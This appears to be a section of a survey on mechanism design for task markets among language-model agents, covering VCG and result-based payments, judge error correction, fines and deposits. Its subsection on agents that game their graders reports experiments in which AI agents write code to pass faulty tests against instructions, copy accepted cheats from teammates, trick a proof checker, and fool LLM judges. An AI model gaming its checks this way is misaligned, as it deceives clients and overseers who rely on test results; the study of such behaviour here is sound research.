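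Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restores the principle by separating the claim from the evidence. An agent may claim any type, and the mechanism specifies the outcome and the evidence the agent must show. In the example, an agent that claims to be type 2 or 3 must present as 3 to be accepted. Type 1 can't do that, so it gains nothing by a false claim. Type 2 can truthfully claim to be type 2. The claims are now honest, although type 2 still has to inflate its test result.

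Strausz shows that an operator that cannot demand particular evidence can achieve the same outcomes as one that can, provided it can attach a result that is bad for every type, such as a large fine, to the presentations it wants to discourage. Evidence is valuable even where the original principle fails. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive, and show that partial verification can allow some efficient trades that would otherwise be impossible.

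### Types that are hard to compute or put into words

When the operator simulates an agent's strategy, it plays the best strategy even for an agent that would never have found it. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2004 that this can make the outcome worse. Their example allows no payments or lotteries. An operator picks a team of fixed size from a pool in which some pairs conflict, and finding a team without conflicts is NP-complete.

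Some participants want one particular team, and others want any team without conflicts. A second party benefits from a team that contains a conflict. The best honest mechanism has to find a conflict-free team for a flexible participant, who could otherwise find one and pretend to want only that team. A simpler mechanism avoids this hard problem by giving the flexible participant a team with a conflict. If the participant finds a conflict-free team and lies to get it, total utility is the same as under the best honest mechanism. If not, total utility is 2 instead of 1.

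Working out one's own type can also take effort. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, treat this effort as part of an agent's strategy. Suppose A must spend 2 tokens on a trial run to learn its cost. If it expects B to bid 15, the trial is probably a waste. Once A knows its cost, an honest bid is still best under the second-price rule, but whether A should run the trial depends on what it expects the others to bid.

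Describing the type may be the hardest part for an agent built on a language model. B's 0.9 is not stored in the model, and B may misjudge itself, so someone has to run B on similar tasks and count the successes. The number also applies to only one task. Across a stream of contracts, B's probability of success might vary with their length, language and subject, so its full type is a long list or a complicated function. B may also have a different cost for each combination of tasks, which makes the list longer still.

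Agents might convey more of this information in free text than in a form. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes that agents report in ordinary language and that a language model choose the outcome and payments. One version pays agents according to how consistent the model judges their reports to be. Honesty is then an equilibrium if the model understands the situation well enough and the agents' information overlaps, so that the others' honest reports expose a false one. The second requirement is a poor fit for capability claims. If only B's owner has seen how B handles Portuguese contracts, nothing A and C report will contradict an exaggeration.

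An indirect mechanism can sometimes use knowledge that an agent can't describe. The operator could show B a particular contract, offer 35 tokens payable on success, and ask only whether B accepts. B's answer can then depend on details of the contract that no form has a field for. In principle a direct mechanism could reproduce the result, but B would first have to report how it would respond to every contract it might see.

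## Why capability claims must be paid on results

Costs and abilities are both private information, but false reports about them harm different parties. If agent A reports a cost of 10 tokens for work that costs it 20, A still bears the 20. If A reports that it always succeeds but actually succeeds half the time, the client bears the failures. VCG payments make an honest cost report optimal because each agent bears its own cost. The proof doesn't cover claims whose consequences fall on someone else.

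The earlier VCG examples avoided this difficulty by assuming that every agent succeeds. Now let A, B and C have their original success probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, which give surpluses of 30, 60 and 55 tokens.

### Paying for a claimed ability

An operator could put the reported probabilities directly into the VCG formula. The winner would receive the client's expected value, calculated from the winner's own claim, minus the best surplus available without the winner. If all three agents are honest, B wins and receives 90 − 55 = 35 tokens, 5 more than its cost.

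But suppose A claims to be certain of success. Its apparent surplus is 80, so it wins the task and receives 100 − 60 = 40 tokens for work that costs it 20, a gain of 20 tokens. The client pays 40 for an attempt worth 50 on average, so it expects to keep 10 tokens instead of 55.

B is also tempted to claim certainty, even though it deserves the job, because doing so would raise its payment from 35 to 45 tokens. Every agent therefore does best to claim a probability of 1, and the operator learns nothing from the claims. If all three do so, their reports differ only in cost, so A wins with the lowest cost and receives 30 tokens. This is the same result as an ordinary second-price auction on cost, which picks the wrong agent.

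The earlier proof assumed that agent i could not change R(x), the others' reported value for a given assignment. But R(x) includes the client's value, which now depends on i's probability of success when i does the work, so i can raise R(x) by claiming a higher probability. Economists call values *interdependent* when what one participant knows affects what an outcome is worth to another. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, trace the problem to the agent's type, which usually affects only what the agent prefers but here also affects what happens.

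### Paying on the result

Their solution is to replace the winner's claim with the result of its work:

payment = (100 if the work succeeds, 0 if it fails) − (the best reported surplus without the winner)

The claims still decide who gets the task, but the winner's own claim no longer enters its payment. A negative payment is a fine.

| Winner | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Expected payment | Expected profit |
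|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, honest | 45 | −55 | 35 | 5 |
| A, claiming certainty | 40 | −60 | −10 | −30 |

B expects to receive exactly what the VCG formula would have given it for an honest report. A's false claim, which earned it 20 tokens before, now loses it 30. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014, first published in 2009) gives a similar example in which an overclaiming agent would gain 80 under the first rule and lose 70 under the second.

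B also gains nothing by understating its ability. If it promised 0.86, it would still win the task and face the same possible payments, 45 or −55. If it promised 0.8, C would get the task and B would lose its expected profit of 5.

Paying on results does not make agents report honestly unless they are also fined for failure. Suppose the operator hires the agent with the highest reported surplus and pays a flat 50 tokens for success and nothing for failure. A expects 25 tokens for work that costs it 20, B expects 45 for work that costs it 30, and C expects 47.5 for work that costs it 40. All three expect to profit from the task, so all three exaggerate to win it. If the work costs the agents nothing, they can't lose by winning the task unless they are fined. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, the online copy of a 2002 conference paper, note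 that such agents will claim to be certain of success under any rule that never fines them.

The operator can't waive the fine either. If it subtracted nothing from the winner's payment, A could claim certainty, collect 100 tokens half the time and expect a profit of 30. To keep A honest, the operator would have to subtract nothing from anyone's payment, including those of idle agents. A and C would then receive 60 tokens each for doing nothing and B would expect 90, so the client would pay 210 tokens on average for work worth 90.

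### The proof for one task

Let p be agent i's true probability of success, c its true cost, and H the best reported surplus that the operator could obtain without i. H is never below zero, because the operator can leave the task undone. If i wins, it expects to receive 100p − H and it bears the cost c, so

expected profit of i = (100p − c) − H

The part in brackets is i's true surplus. Nothing in the formula depends on i's report, since p shows up in the work itself and H comes from the other agents. If i loses, its profit is zero. Agent i therefore wants to win when its true surplus is above H and to lose when it is below, and an honest report produces that result. This is true for any H, whether or not the others are honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy. An honest agent never expects a negative profit from taking part.

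The proof shows that an honest report is optimal, but not that it is the only optimal one. B could claim a cost of 40 and a success probability of 1, which also gives a surplus of 60, and get the same task on the same terms. The operator can rely on the reports to choose the right agent, but it has less reason to publish B's reported 0.9 as a rating for other clients.

The client ends up with H whether the work succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the client gains 100 and pays 100 − H. If it fails, the client gains nothing from the work but collects a fine of H. With honest reports, H is 55 tokens, so B is effectively buying the job from the client for 55 tokens and keeping whatever it produces. The client is also protected from false claims. If A wins by claiming certainty, the client receives 60 tokens whether or not A succeeds. The loss falls on A and on B, which misses its profit of 5 tokens.

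The agent now bears all the risk. After subtracting its cost, B gains 15 tokens nine times in ten and loses 85 one time in ten. The proof assumes that B's owner cares only about the average, that the operator can collect the fine (for example, from a deposit), and that someone judges the result correctly.

The payment also discourages an agent from taking the job and not doing it. Once hired, B can skip the work and save 30 tokens, but it then pays the fine of 55. If it does the work, it expects a net gain of 5 tokens. Porter and colleagues explain that the payment has this effect because it gives an agent the same interest as the market as a whole. If B opens the contract, finds it unreadable and puts its chance of success at 0.2, it will do better to stop. Stopping is also efficient, because the attempt would cost 30 tokens and be worth only 20 to the client.

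The formula protects the client from false claims by the agents, but it also assumes that the operator knows what success is worth to the client. If the client could declare any value, it would gain by exaggerating. Suppose it declares 180 instead of 100. B still wins, but the terms become 49 tokens for success and a fine of 131 for failure, so B's expected payment falls from 35 to 31.

### Why reports alone are not enough

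In a broad class of cases, no formula based only on reports can remove the need for fines and judges. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved this in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (1999; final version 2001). One of their theorems shows that no mechanism based on reports can be both efficient and honest when a participant has information that matters to others and to the efficient choice, but does not affect the participant's own value for the outcome. The result holds even for Bayesian equilibrium, a weaker standard than dominant strategies, and even if outsiders cover any deficit.

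An agent's ability is information of this kind. Two versions of A might both have a cost of 20, while one succeeds half the time and the other nine times in ten. If payments depend only on reports, any report that is best for one version is best for the other, so the operator can't tell them apart. Making A indifferent between winning and losing would remove its reason to lie, but the operator can't set the right payment because A's cost is also private. A payment that leaves A indifferent at a cost of 20 gives it a reason to win at 19 and to lose at 21.

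The theorem does not apply to payments based on results, because the two versions of A no longer value the same contract equally. If A receives 40 tokens for success and pays a fine of 60 for failure, the weaker version expects to lose 30 after costs, while the stronger one expects to gain 10.

The theorem assumes that agents' private information is statistically independent. That may not be true of AI agents, since two agents built on the same language model are likely to be good and bad at the same tasks. An operator could then, in principle, use one agent's report to check another's. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation would allow some efficient mechanisms, but they note that the known ones are unintuitive and can require arbitrarily large payments.

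### What the operator can learn afterwards

In a 2001 paper, Nisan and Ronen had already studied payments that depend on what the operator sees after the work. Their agents declare how long each job will take them. In this scheme, as Zhang and de Weerdt describe it in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, the operator can watch the jobs run, learn the true times, and fine any liar more than it could have gained by lying.

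An operator can't tell from one failure whether B lied about its success rate, because B could fail once whether its true probability of success is 0.9 or 0.5. Porter and colleagues' rule sets the payments for success and failure so that an agent that shouldn't have won loses money on average, which means the operator doesn't need to identify liars.

The rule also depends on a result that everyone can see. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that an efficient mechanism exists more generally if participants learn what the outcome was worth to them before the final payments. They first report their types, which determine the assignment, and later their actual gains, which determine the payments. In a task market, the client would receive the contract summary, use it and then report its value. This doesn't contradict Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem, which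 doesn't allow for information that arrives after the decision.

The second report is a weak point. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* that participants are indifferent about what they say at that stage, because it doesn't affect their own payments. Participants may also have only a rough, subjective idea of what they gained. Bergemann and colleagues replace the second report in the VCG formula with an estimate based on data that the operator collects anyway, such as clicks on an advertisement. Honesty is then best for each participant if the others are honest, provided that the estimate is right on average and that values are proportional to the quantity it measures.

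One attempt is enough to pay B correctly, although it is weak evidence of B's ability. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, B's results average 0.9, and the client's expected value is 100 times that average. One attempt is not enough if the client gains 100 tokens only when B succeeds at two separate tasks. The true expected value is then 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81, but an operator that estimated B's success rate from a single trial and squared it would get a value of 100 or 0, which averages 90. More trials would reduce this error, and Bergemann and colleagues show that the possible gain from lying shrinks along with it.

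Their study of advertising also covers a case closer to the agent market, in which each advertisement has its own click rate, as each agent has its own success rate. They find that the right payments can't be charged per click, and that the per-click rules an operator could use can be manipulated. The flat fee of 50 tokens per success has a similar weakness.

### When one task depends on another

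If a client has several separate tasks whose values add up, the operator can apply the single-task rule to each, and Porter and colleagues prove that every guarantee still holds. If the tasks are worth more together than apart, honesty remains a dominant strategy, but the client may pay more than it gains.

A chain of tasks is harder. Suppose a contract exists only as a poor scan, so one agent must extract the text before another can summarise it. Only B can do the extraction, at a cost of 30. A and C can each write the summary without fail, at costs of 20 and 40. The finished summary is worth 100 tokens. If the extraction fails, the second agent does not start and bears no cost.

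If B claims to be certain of success, the operator hires B and A for a surplus of 50, compared with 30 if C wrote the summary. Under the result-based rule, A receives 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 tokens if the summary arrives and pays a fine of 60 if it doesn't. If B's claim is true, A profits by 20 tokens. But if B succeeds only half the time, A loses 20 tokens on average, through no fault of its own. A would have done better to overstate its cost and let C have the job.

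Honesty is therefore no longer A's best choice regardless of what B reports, but it is still best if B is honest. If B admits to a success rate of 0.5, the terms change to 70 tokens for success and a fine of 30 for failure, and A expects a profit of 10. Honest reporting is an *ex post equilibrium*, meaning that it is best for each agent whatever the others' types are, as long as the others report honestly. This is weaker than a dominant strategy but stronger than a Bayesian equilibrium, because A needs no beliefs about how able B is likely to be.

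Porter and colleagues proved that any other payment rule that restores dominant strategies here must give up the efficient choice or let either honest agents or the client expect a loss. In their example, scaled to a job worth 100 tokens, B can do both steps, at costs of 40 and 20. A says it can do the first step for 20, but it always fails. Based on these reports, the efficient choice is to give the first step to A and the second to B. A then fails, so B never starts and the client gets nothing.

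B can't receive a positive payment in this case. If it could, an agent that couldn't do the second step could claim the skill and collect the same payment, because nobody would test the claim. But B can profit by declaring costs of 0 and 80, which makes it efficient to give B both steps. The operator then has to pay it at least 80, because an agent that really had those costs would otherwise lose by taking part. B's true costs add up to 60, so it gains at least 20 tokens by lying.

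Zhang and de Weerdt reach a similar result for agents that fail on purpose. They prove that when tasks depend on each other, no efficient mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy, even if the operator can detect every deliberate failure and is willing to let the agents or the client lose. They propose fining the responsible agent more than it could have gained and compensating the others, which makes honesty an ex post equilibrium. But an operator can't distinguish deliberate failures from accidents. B fails one time in ten while doing its best, so a fine that heavy would drive it out of the market.

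Fines can be much smaller if the operator can check costs after the work. Porter and colleagues adapt a rule from Nisan and Ronen in which the operator refunds each agent's verified cost and adds a small share of the surplus achieved. Suppose that in the original market the operator refunds B's 30 tokens and gives each of the three agents 5 per cent of the surplus, whether or not they worked. If B succeeds, the surplus is 70 and each agent gets 3.5 tokens. If B fails, the surplus is −30 and each agent pays 1.5. On average, each agent earns 3 tokens and the client keeps 51.

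A false claim by A would halve everyone's share, including its own. This gives A only a weak reason to be honest, since the lie would cost it just 1.5 tokens. If winning the task brings A another benefit, such as access to the client's data, that benefit may easily be worth more. Honesty is also only an ex post equilibrium under this rule, because A's share depends on the true ability of whichever agent does the work.

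Costs may be easier to check for AI agents than for human contractors, because an operator that runs the computing can measure how much each agent uses.

### Agents that rate each other

The single-task rule lets each agent report only its own ability. Ramchurn and colleagues call this a serious drawback, because an agent may misjudge itself or have a lower standard of success than the client. They let agents rate each other as well, and the client combines the ratings into a single probability.

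This creates a new way to cheat. In one of their examples, scaled here to 100 tokens, agents D and E can do a task at no cost, and the client averages their ratings.

| | Rating of D | Rating of E |
|---|---|---|
| By D | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| By E | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

E should get the task. Suppose the operator uses the result-based rule but ignores all of D's reports when calculating D's payment. D can then rate E at 0, which lowers E's average to 0.3, so D wins with 0.7. Without D's ratings, E's score would be its own 0.6, so D receives 100 − 60 = 40 tokens if it succeeds and pays 60 if it fails. D therefore expects to gain 10 tokens by underrating a better competitor.

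Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by also paying the agents that don't get the job. In the example, both agents receive 40 tokens if the task succeeds and pay 60 if it fails, whichever of them does it. D then wants the more capable agent to get the job, so it has a reason to rate E honestly. The agents need to report only once, because the payments depend on a result that everyone can see.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here only if each agent takes the others' ratings at face value when it estimates the chance of success. Otherwise, honesty is an ex post equilibrium. The rule is also expensive. When E succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the client expects to pay 40 tokens in total for work worth 80. Agents that did not work on the task must pay fines when it fails, which few owners would accept in an open market.

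### IEMAS, a VCG market for language-model agents

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies VCG payments in a system that distributes clients' requests among language-model agents with different owners. Its March 2026 abstract claims that the design "guarantees truthful capability reporting". The proofs do not show this, because the agents never report their capabilities.

A trusted intermediary, called a proxy hub, predicts how well each agent would handle each request, how long it would take and what it would cost. The hub bases these predictions on the agent's past work, its current load and how much of the conversation it has already processed, since a model can store and reuse its earlier computations. The hub then finds the assignment with the highest total value minus cost. This is a matching problem that it can solve exactly, as VCG payments require.

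The VCG payments apply to the clients. Each client pays its agent's cost plus whatever its request costs the other clients by taking up capacity. Liu and colleagues assume that agents report their costs honestly, on the grounds that the hub can measure those costs. Under their theorem, clients do best to report their true values if the agents are truthful. They mention that similar payments could be defined for agents but don't define them.

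Agents receive only their cost. If the hub relied on B to report that cost, B would gain by overstating it, so the design depends on measuring cost accurately. The hub calculates cost from listed prices and the amount of text processed, but it learns how much stored computation an agent reused from the agent's own server, and a dishonest owner could alter that figure.

In tests with small open models, IEMAS often reduced costs and delays, though by less than its headline figures suggest. The abstract reports a 35 per cent reduction in cost and a reduction in delay of up to 2.9 times. The cost figure compares IEMAS with MFRouter on the CoQA conversations. RouterDC was cheaper than MFRouter on that set, and IEMAS cost 27 per cent less than RouterDC. The delay figure matches a comparison with GMTRouter on QuAC, a set with longer texts, and measures the wait for the first piece of output, not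 the time to a complete answer. Choosing agents at random was also much faster than GMTRouter on that test.

| Test | IEMAS cost | Lowest cost among the others | IEMAS wait (ms) | Shortest wait among the others (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 6.94 | 9.53 (RouterDC) | 354.5 | 342.2 (GMTRouter) |
| QuAC | 15.87 | 15.37 (MFRouter) | 162.1 | 189.1 (random choice) |
| HotpotQA | 28.69 | 34.18 (RouterDC) | 284.2 | 372.0 (GMTRouter) |

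The hub's average prediction error, on a normalised scale, was 0.101 for delay, 0.090 for cost and 0.069 for accuracy. These errors are fairly small, but they could change who gets a task. If the hub put B's success probability at 0.83 instead of 0.9, B's apparent surplus would fall to 53 and C would win. The accuracy predictor also learned from test questions with known answers, which a client with a new contract to summarise doesn't have.

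Liu and colleagues also tested honesty by simulating four fixed bidding strategies over 100 rounds, with no language model choosing the bids. One bidder was honest, one always bid high, one always bid low and one bid at random around its true value. The honest bidder earned the most. Liu and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy, but the simulation can't establish that because it leaves most strategies and opponents untested. They also attribute the dishonest bidders' lower profits partly to penalties for poor performance, but their payment formula contains no such penalties.

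Predicting an agent's ability from its past work is a reasonable alternative to asking for it, since the agent then has no report to falsify. But an agent can still do careful work until its record is good and then switch to a cheaper model, and its pay won't fall until the hub updates its predictions and sends it fewer requests. IEMAS already scores the quality of each answer after it is delivered, but it uses the score to update its predictions, not to set the agent's pay for that answer.

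## Judging the work and collecting penalties

Under the result-based rule, B receives 45 tokens if its work succeeds and pays a fine of 55 if it fails. Someone has to judge whether the work succeeded, and someone has to collect the fine if it didn't. The judge may be a person, an automated test or another language model, and all of them make mistakes. B's owner may not have 55 tokens, or may have left the market by the time the fine is due.

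### Correcting for a judge's errors

Suppose the judge fails good work with probability m and passes bad work with probability f. An agent with a true success probability of p then passes with probability

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − m − f)

Let s be 1 if the work passes and 0 if it doesn't. The average of s is the probability above, so subtracting f and dividing by 1 − m − f gives back p. The operator can therefore put this adjusted result into the payment:

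payment = 100 × (s − f)/(1 − m − f) − H

As before, H is the best reported surplus without the winner, which is 55 when B wins. The winner's expected payment is again 100p − H, so honesty is still a dominant strategy.

If m = 0.05 and f = 0.15, the divisor is 0.8. A pass then counts as 1.0625 successes and a fail as −0.1875, so B receives 51.25 tokens for a pass and pays 73.75 for a fail. B passes 87 per cent of the time, so its expected payment is still 35 tokens.

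The correction keeps B's average payment right but makes the job riskier for B. The gap between B's two payments grows from 100 tokens to 125, and about a third of B's fines are for good work. If the judge were worse, failing 30 per cent of good work and passing 40 per cent of bad work, B would receive 145 tokens for a pass and pay 188 for a fail. If the judge's two error rates, m and f, add up to 1, good and bad work pass equally often, so no correction is possible.

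The operator also has to know the error rates, which must be the same for every agent and beyond the agents' influence. Estimating them takes human effort. Rogan and Gladen published the same correction for screening tests in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, and estimate m and f from a sample of answers that people have also graded. In one of their examples, the judge passes 30 per cent of bad answers and fails 10 per cent of good ones, and narrowing a model's accuracy to a range 0.1 wide takes about 200 human-graded answers. In our market, a range of 0.1 in an agent's success probability is worth 10 tokens, twice the difference in surplus between B and C.

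Some evidence suggests that a judge's error rates differ between agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on test questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge's value of 1 − m − f was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler corrected both scores with shared error rates, it appeared to be 21.8 points behind. With separate rates for each model, the same formula no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its range for Gemma ran from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead. The judges treated the two models more evenly on mathematics questions, though the shared correction still showed a gap of about 6 points between models that were almost equal.

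An error of this kind can change who gets the job. Suppose the operator uses f = 0.15 for everyone, but A's failed summaries read so smoothly that the judge passes 70 per cent of them. A then passes 82.5 per cent of the time, and the corrected formula pays A as if its success probability were 0.84. If A reports that figure, it takes the job from B with an apparent surplus of 64 and expects a profit of 4 tokens. The client expects to keep 26 tokens instead of 55.

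### The Error-Aware Reverse Auction

An operator that doesn't know the error rates can leave the agents to predict them. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, do this for routing, the task of choosing which language model should answer each query. A router normally predicts every model's performance itself. In their auction, the models' providers make the predictions:

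1. The operator commits to a fixed evaluator, which will mark the winner's answer as acceptable or not.
2. Each provider estimates the probability that the evaluator will accept its answer, and reports this probability and its cost.
3. The operator gives each provider a score, equal to the value of an accepted answer times the reported probability, minus the reported cost. The highest positive score wins.
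4. The winner answers the query. It receives the full value if the evaluator accepts the answer and nothing if not, minus the runner-up's score in either case.

This is the result-based rule with an uncorrected verdict, so agents report their chance of passing rather than their chance of success. With the judge from the first example, the scores are as follows.

| Agent | Probability of success | Probability of passing | True surplus | Score |
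|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.55 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.87 | 60 | 57 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.91 | 55 | 51 |

B wins, and it receives 49 tokens if its work passes and pays 51 if it fails. B expects a profit of 6 tokens, and the client expects to keep 54.

The earlier proof still holds when the probability of passing replaces the probability of success. Reporting an honest score is a dominant strategy, provided that a provider can learn nothing new from the other providers' scores about how the evaluator will treat its own answer. If those scores could change its estimate by up to 0.05, it could gain at most 5 tokens by misreporting on a task worth 100. By its own estimate, an honest provider never loses on average by taking part. The client also doesn't lose on average if the evaluator is no more generous than it should be, or if the runner-up's score is high enough to offset the evaluator's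 generosity.

However, the auction may not choose the best agent. With this judge, raising an agent's success probability from 0 to 1 adds only 80 tokens to its score, which favours low-cost, less reliable agents. An agent with a cost of 12 and a success probability of 0.7 would score 59 and beat B, even though its surplus of 58 is lower than B's 60. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss of surplus is at most proportional to the combined size of the evaluator's and the providers' errors.

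The auction was tested on RouterBench, a collection of answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It had higher average quality than five other routers over a shared range of costs on all six sets of questions. Its lead over the next best router ranged from 0.0003 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also lost the least surplus when a language model did some of the judging. The operator's computing time per query stayed almost constant as the number of models grew from 3 to 11, while a central router's roughly tripled. One drawback is that providers see the client's query even when they don't win it.

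These tests measure how well the auction assigns queries, not whether it gets providers to report honestly. Small prediction programs produced all the bids, without any deliberate misreporting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may tailor their answers to the evaluator instead of the user's needs. Such a provider could honestly report its chance of passing and still win work it shouldn't.

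### Testing a whole delivery

A client that buys a large batch of work can check an agent's claim directly. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) studies a buyer of data whose sellers differ in cost and quality. Each seller reports a price and a quality. The seller with the lowest price per unit of information wins, and its payment is set by the runner-up's score. The buyer then runs a statistical test on the delivered data. If the data are clearly worse than promised, the buyer pays nothing, and the seller bears its own costs but pays no further fine.

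Honesty is only approximately optimal under this rule. A seller gains by claiming slightly less quality than it has, in case it fails the test, and by raising its price slightly to cover the remaining risk. Hu and colleagues prove that both adjustments shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows. In a simulation based on human labels for images, a strict test led sellers to understate their quality considerably, while a lenient test brought them closer to honesty.

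The same approach could suit a client with 200 contracts to summarise. Suppose B promises a success rate of 0.9 and the client refuses to pay if fewer than 170 summaries are good. If B's claim is true, B fails this test about 1 per cent of the time, while A would almost never pass. But an agent with a true rate of 0.85 would pass about half the time, so agents could still profit from small exaggerations. For a single contract, refusing to pay for failure is not enough, because this is equivalent to the flat fee per success that led all three agents to exaggerate.

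### Fines for detected misreports

Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, fine the false report instead of the failed work. In their market, household devices trade electricity, and the operator uses a quick method that achieves at least a share α of the best possible surplus. VCG payments then no longer guarantee honesty. The operator detects a false bid with probability ρ and fines the bidder at once. Shao and colleagues find that honesty is optimal if

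fine > (1 − α)C/ρ

where C is the most that one participant can add to the total surplus. If α = 0.9, C = 50 tokens and ρ = 0.8, the fine must be above 6.25 tokens. If the operator detects only half as many false bids, the fine must double.

This formula probably sets the fine too low, because an agent's possible gain depends on what the whole market loses rather than on what the agent adds. In the earlier market of a hundred agents, an agent could gain up to five times its normal profit, but Shao and colleagues' limit would be a twentieth of that profit. An operator would be safer using the total surplus in place of C.

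The paper's simulation with twelve learning agents supports the general pattern. More than 90 per cent of bids were honest when α was at least 0.8, and agents learned to misreport when it was 0.6 or less. In a borderline case, doubling the fine eliminated misreporting, but halving it did not. However, the simulated method only scaled back the best allocation, which may give agents fewer chances to gain by misreporting than a real shortcut would. The operator also needs to know each bidder's true value to recognise a false bid, and can't determine a success rate from a single task.

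### Agents that game their graders

So far we have assumed that the judge's mistakes are accidental. But an agent can also look for work that passes without being good, which raises f for that agent and makes any earlier estimate of f useless.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy grading in language model training, finds that nobody has tested the standard corrections against errors that a model can exploit. It also describes an attempt to harden a judge by training it on short pieces of text known to fool it. This cut the average number of wrongly passed answers from 655 to 42 over ten training runs. A new search then found other pieces that got between 9 and 31 per cent of bad answers past the hardened judges.

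Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating starts and spreads. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and only code written specially to satisfy it would pass, which the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Judging the work by whether it passed every test would therefore favor agents that cheated over those that submitted correct code.

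Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. When given an added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. This is a concern for result-based payments because an operator using them has to announce that it pays for work that passes.

Cheating also spread between agents. When agents saw in the team's work record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one.

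A better judge only partly solved this. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

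Vaid's agents were not working for money, so a fine for rejected work might have discouraged the copying. The experiments also used only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. But agents can also find cheats themselves. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that tricked an automatic proof checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones.

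The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how strongly cheating spreads in practice. In one incident, agents probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. This objection applies less to Vaid's experiments, which controlled what the agents saw. An operator that publishes accepted work to help clients compare agents could therefore also teach agents how to fool its judge.

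### Fines, deposits and who can afford them

Even a perfect judge doesn't help if the operator can't collect the fine. Suppose a new agent D, unrelated to the D in the rating example, has a cost of 1 token and a success probability of 0.2, so its true surplus is 19. If it claims to be certain of success, it beats B's surplus of 60, then receives 40 tokens if it succeeds or owes a fine of 60 if it fails.

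| Most that the operator can collect | D's expected profit from the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 8.75 | 0 |
| 60 (the full fine) | −41 |

Without a fine, D earns 40 tokens one time in five, which more than covers its cost. A would only break even with the same claim, because a failed attempt costs it 20 tokens. The danger therefore comes mainly from agents that can produce bad work cheaply, as language models often can.

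A large enough deposit solves the problem. The operator takes the money before the work starts and keeps some or all of it after a failure. A deposit of 8.75 tokens removes D's gain, but an agent with the same cost and a success probability of 0.5 would still profit from claiming it was certain to succeed unless the deposit was 38. The closer an agent's true surplus is to B's, the closer the necessary deposit is to the full 60. A small deposit therefore keeps out the worst overclaimers but admits some that do less harm.

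Deposits must be larger when the judge makes errors. With the judge that passes 15 per cent of bad work and fails 5 per cent of good work, the corrected rule pays D 46.25 tokens for a pass. The deposit needed to remove D's gain rises from 8.75 to about 19 tokens, and the full fine rises from 60 to 78.75.

Honest agents have to post deposits too. B must put up 55 tokens, or 73.75 with the noisy judge, for a job on which it expects to earn 5. An owner with a hundred such jobs can manage this easily, because it expects about ten failures and its income from the other ninety covers the fines, which the operator could deduct. An owner with one agent and no earlier earnings has to find the whole deposit in advance. If B's owner can't, C gets the job even though B is the better agent, and the market loses 5 tokens of surplus.

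Strong competition makes this worse, because the fine equals the best surplus available without the winner. If B drops out, C faces a fine of only 30. If another agent as good as B joins, B's fine rises to 60 and its expected profit falls to zero.

Chen and colleagues suggest that each provider keep a prefunded reserve from which the operator can take fines, and say that this leaves their mechanism unchanged. That is true only if the reserve covers the largest possible fine. They note elsewhere that their theory doesn't extend to limited penalties or to payments that can't be negative.

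### Reputation in place of a deposit

An agent that expects more work already stands to lose that work if it fails. B earns an average of 5 tokens a job, so losing eleven future jobs would cost it as much as a fine of 55 tokens. A market that records failures might therefore need smaller deposits.

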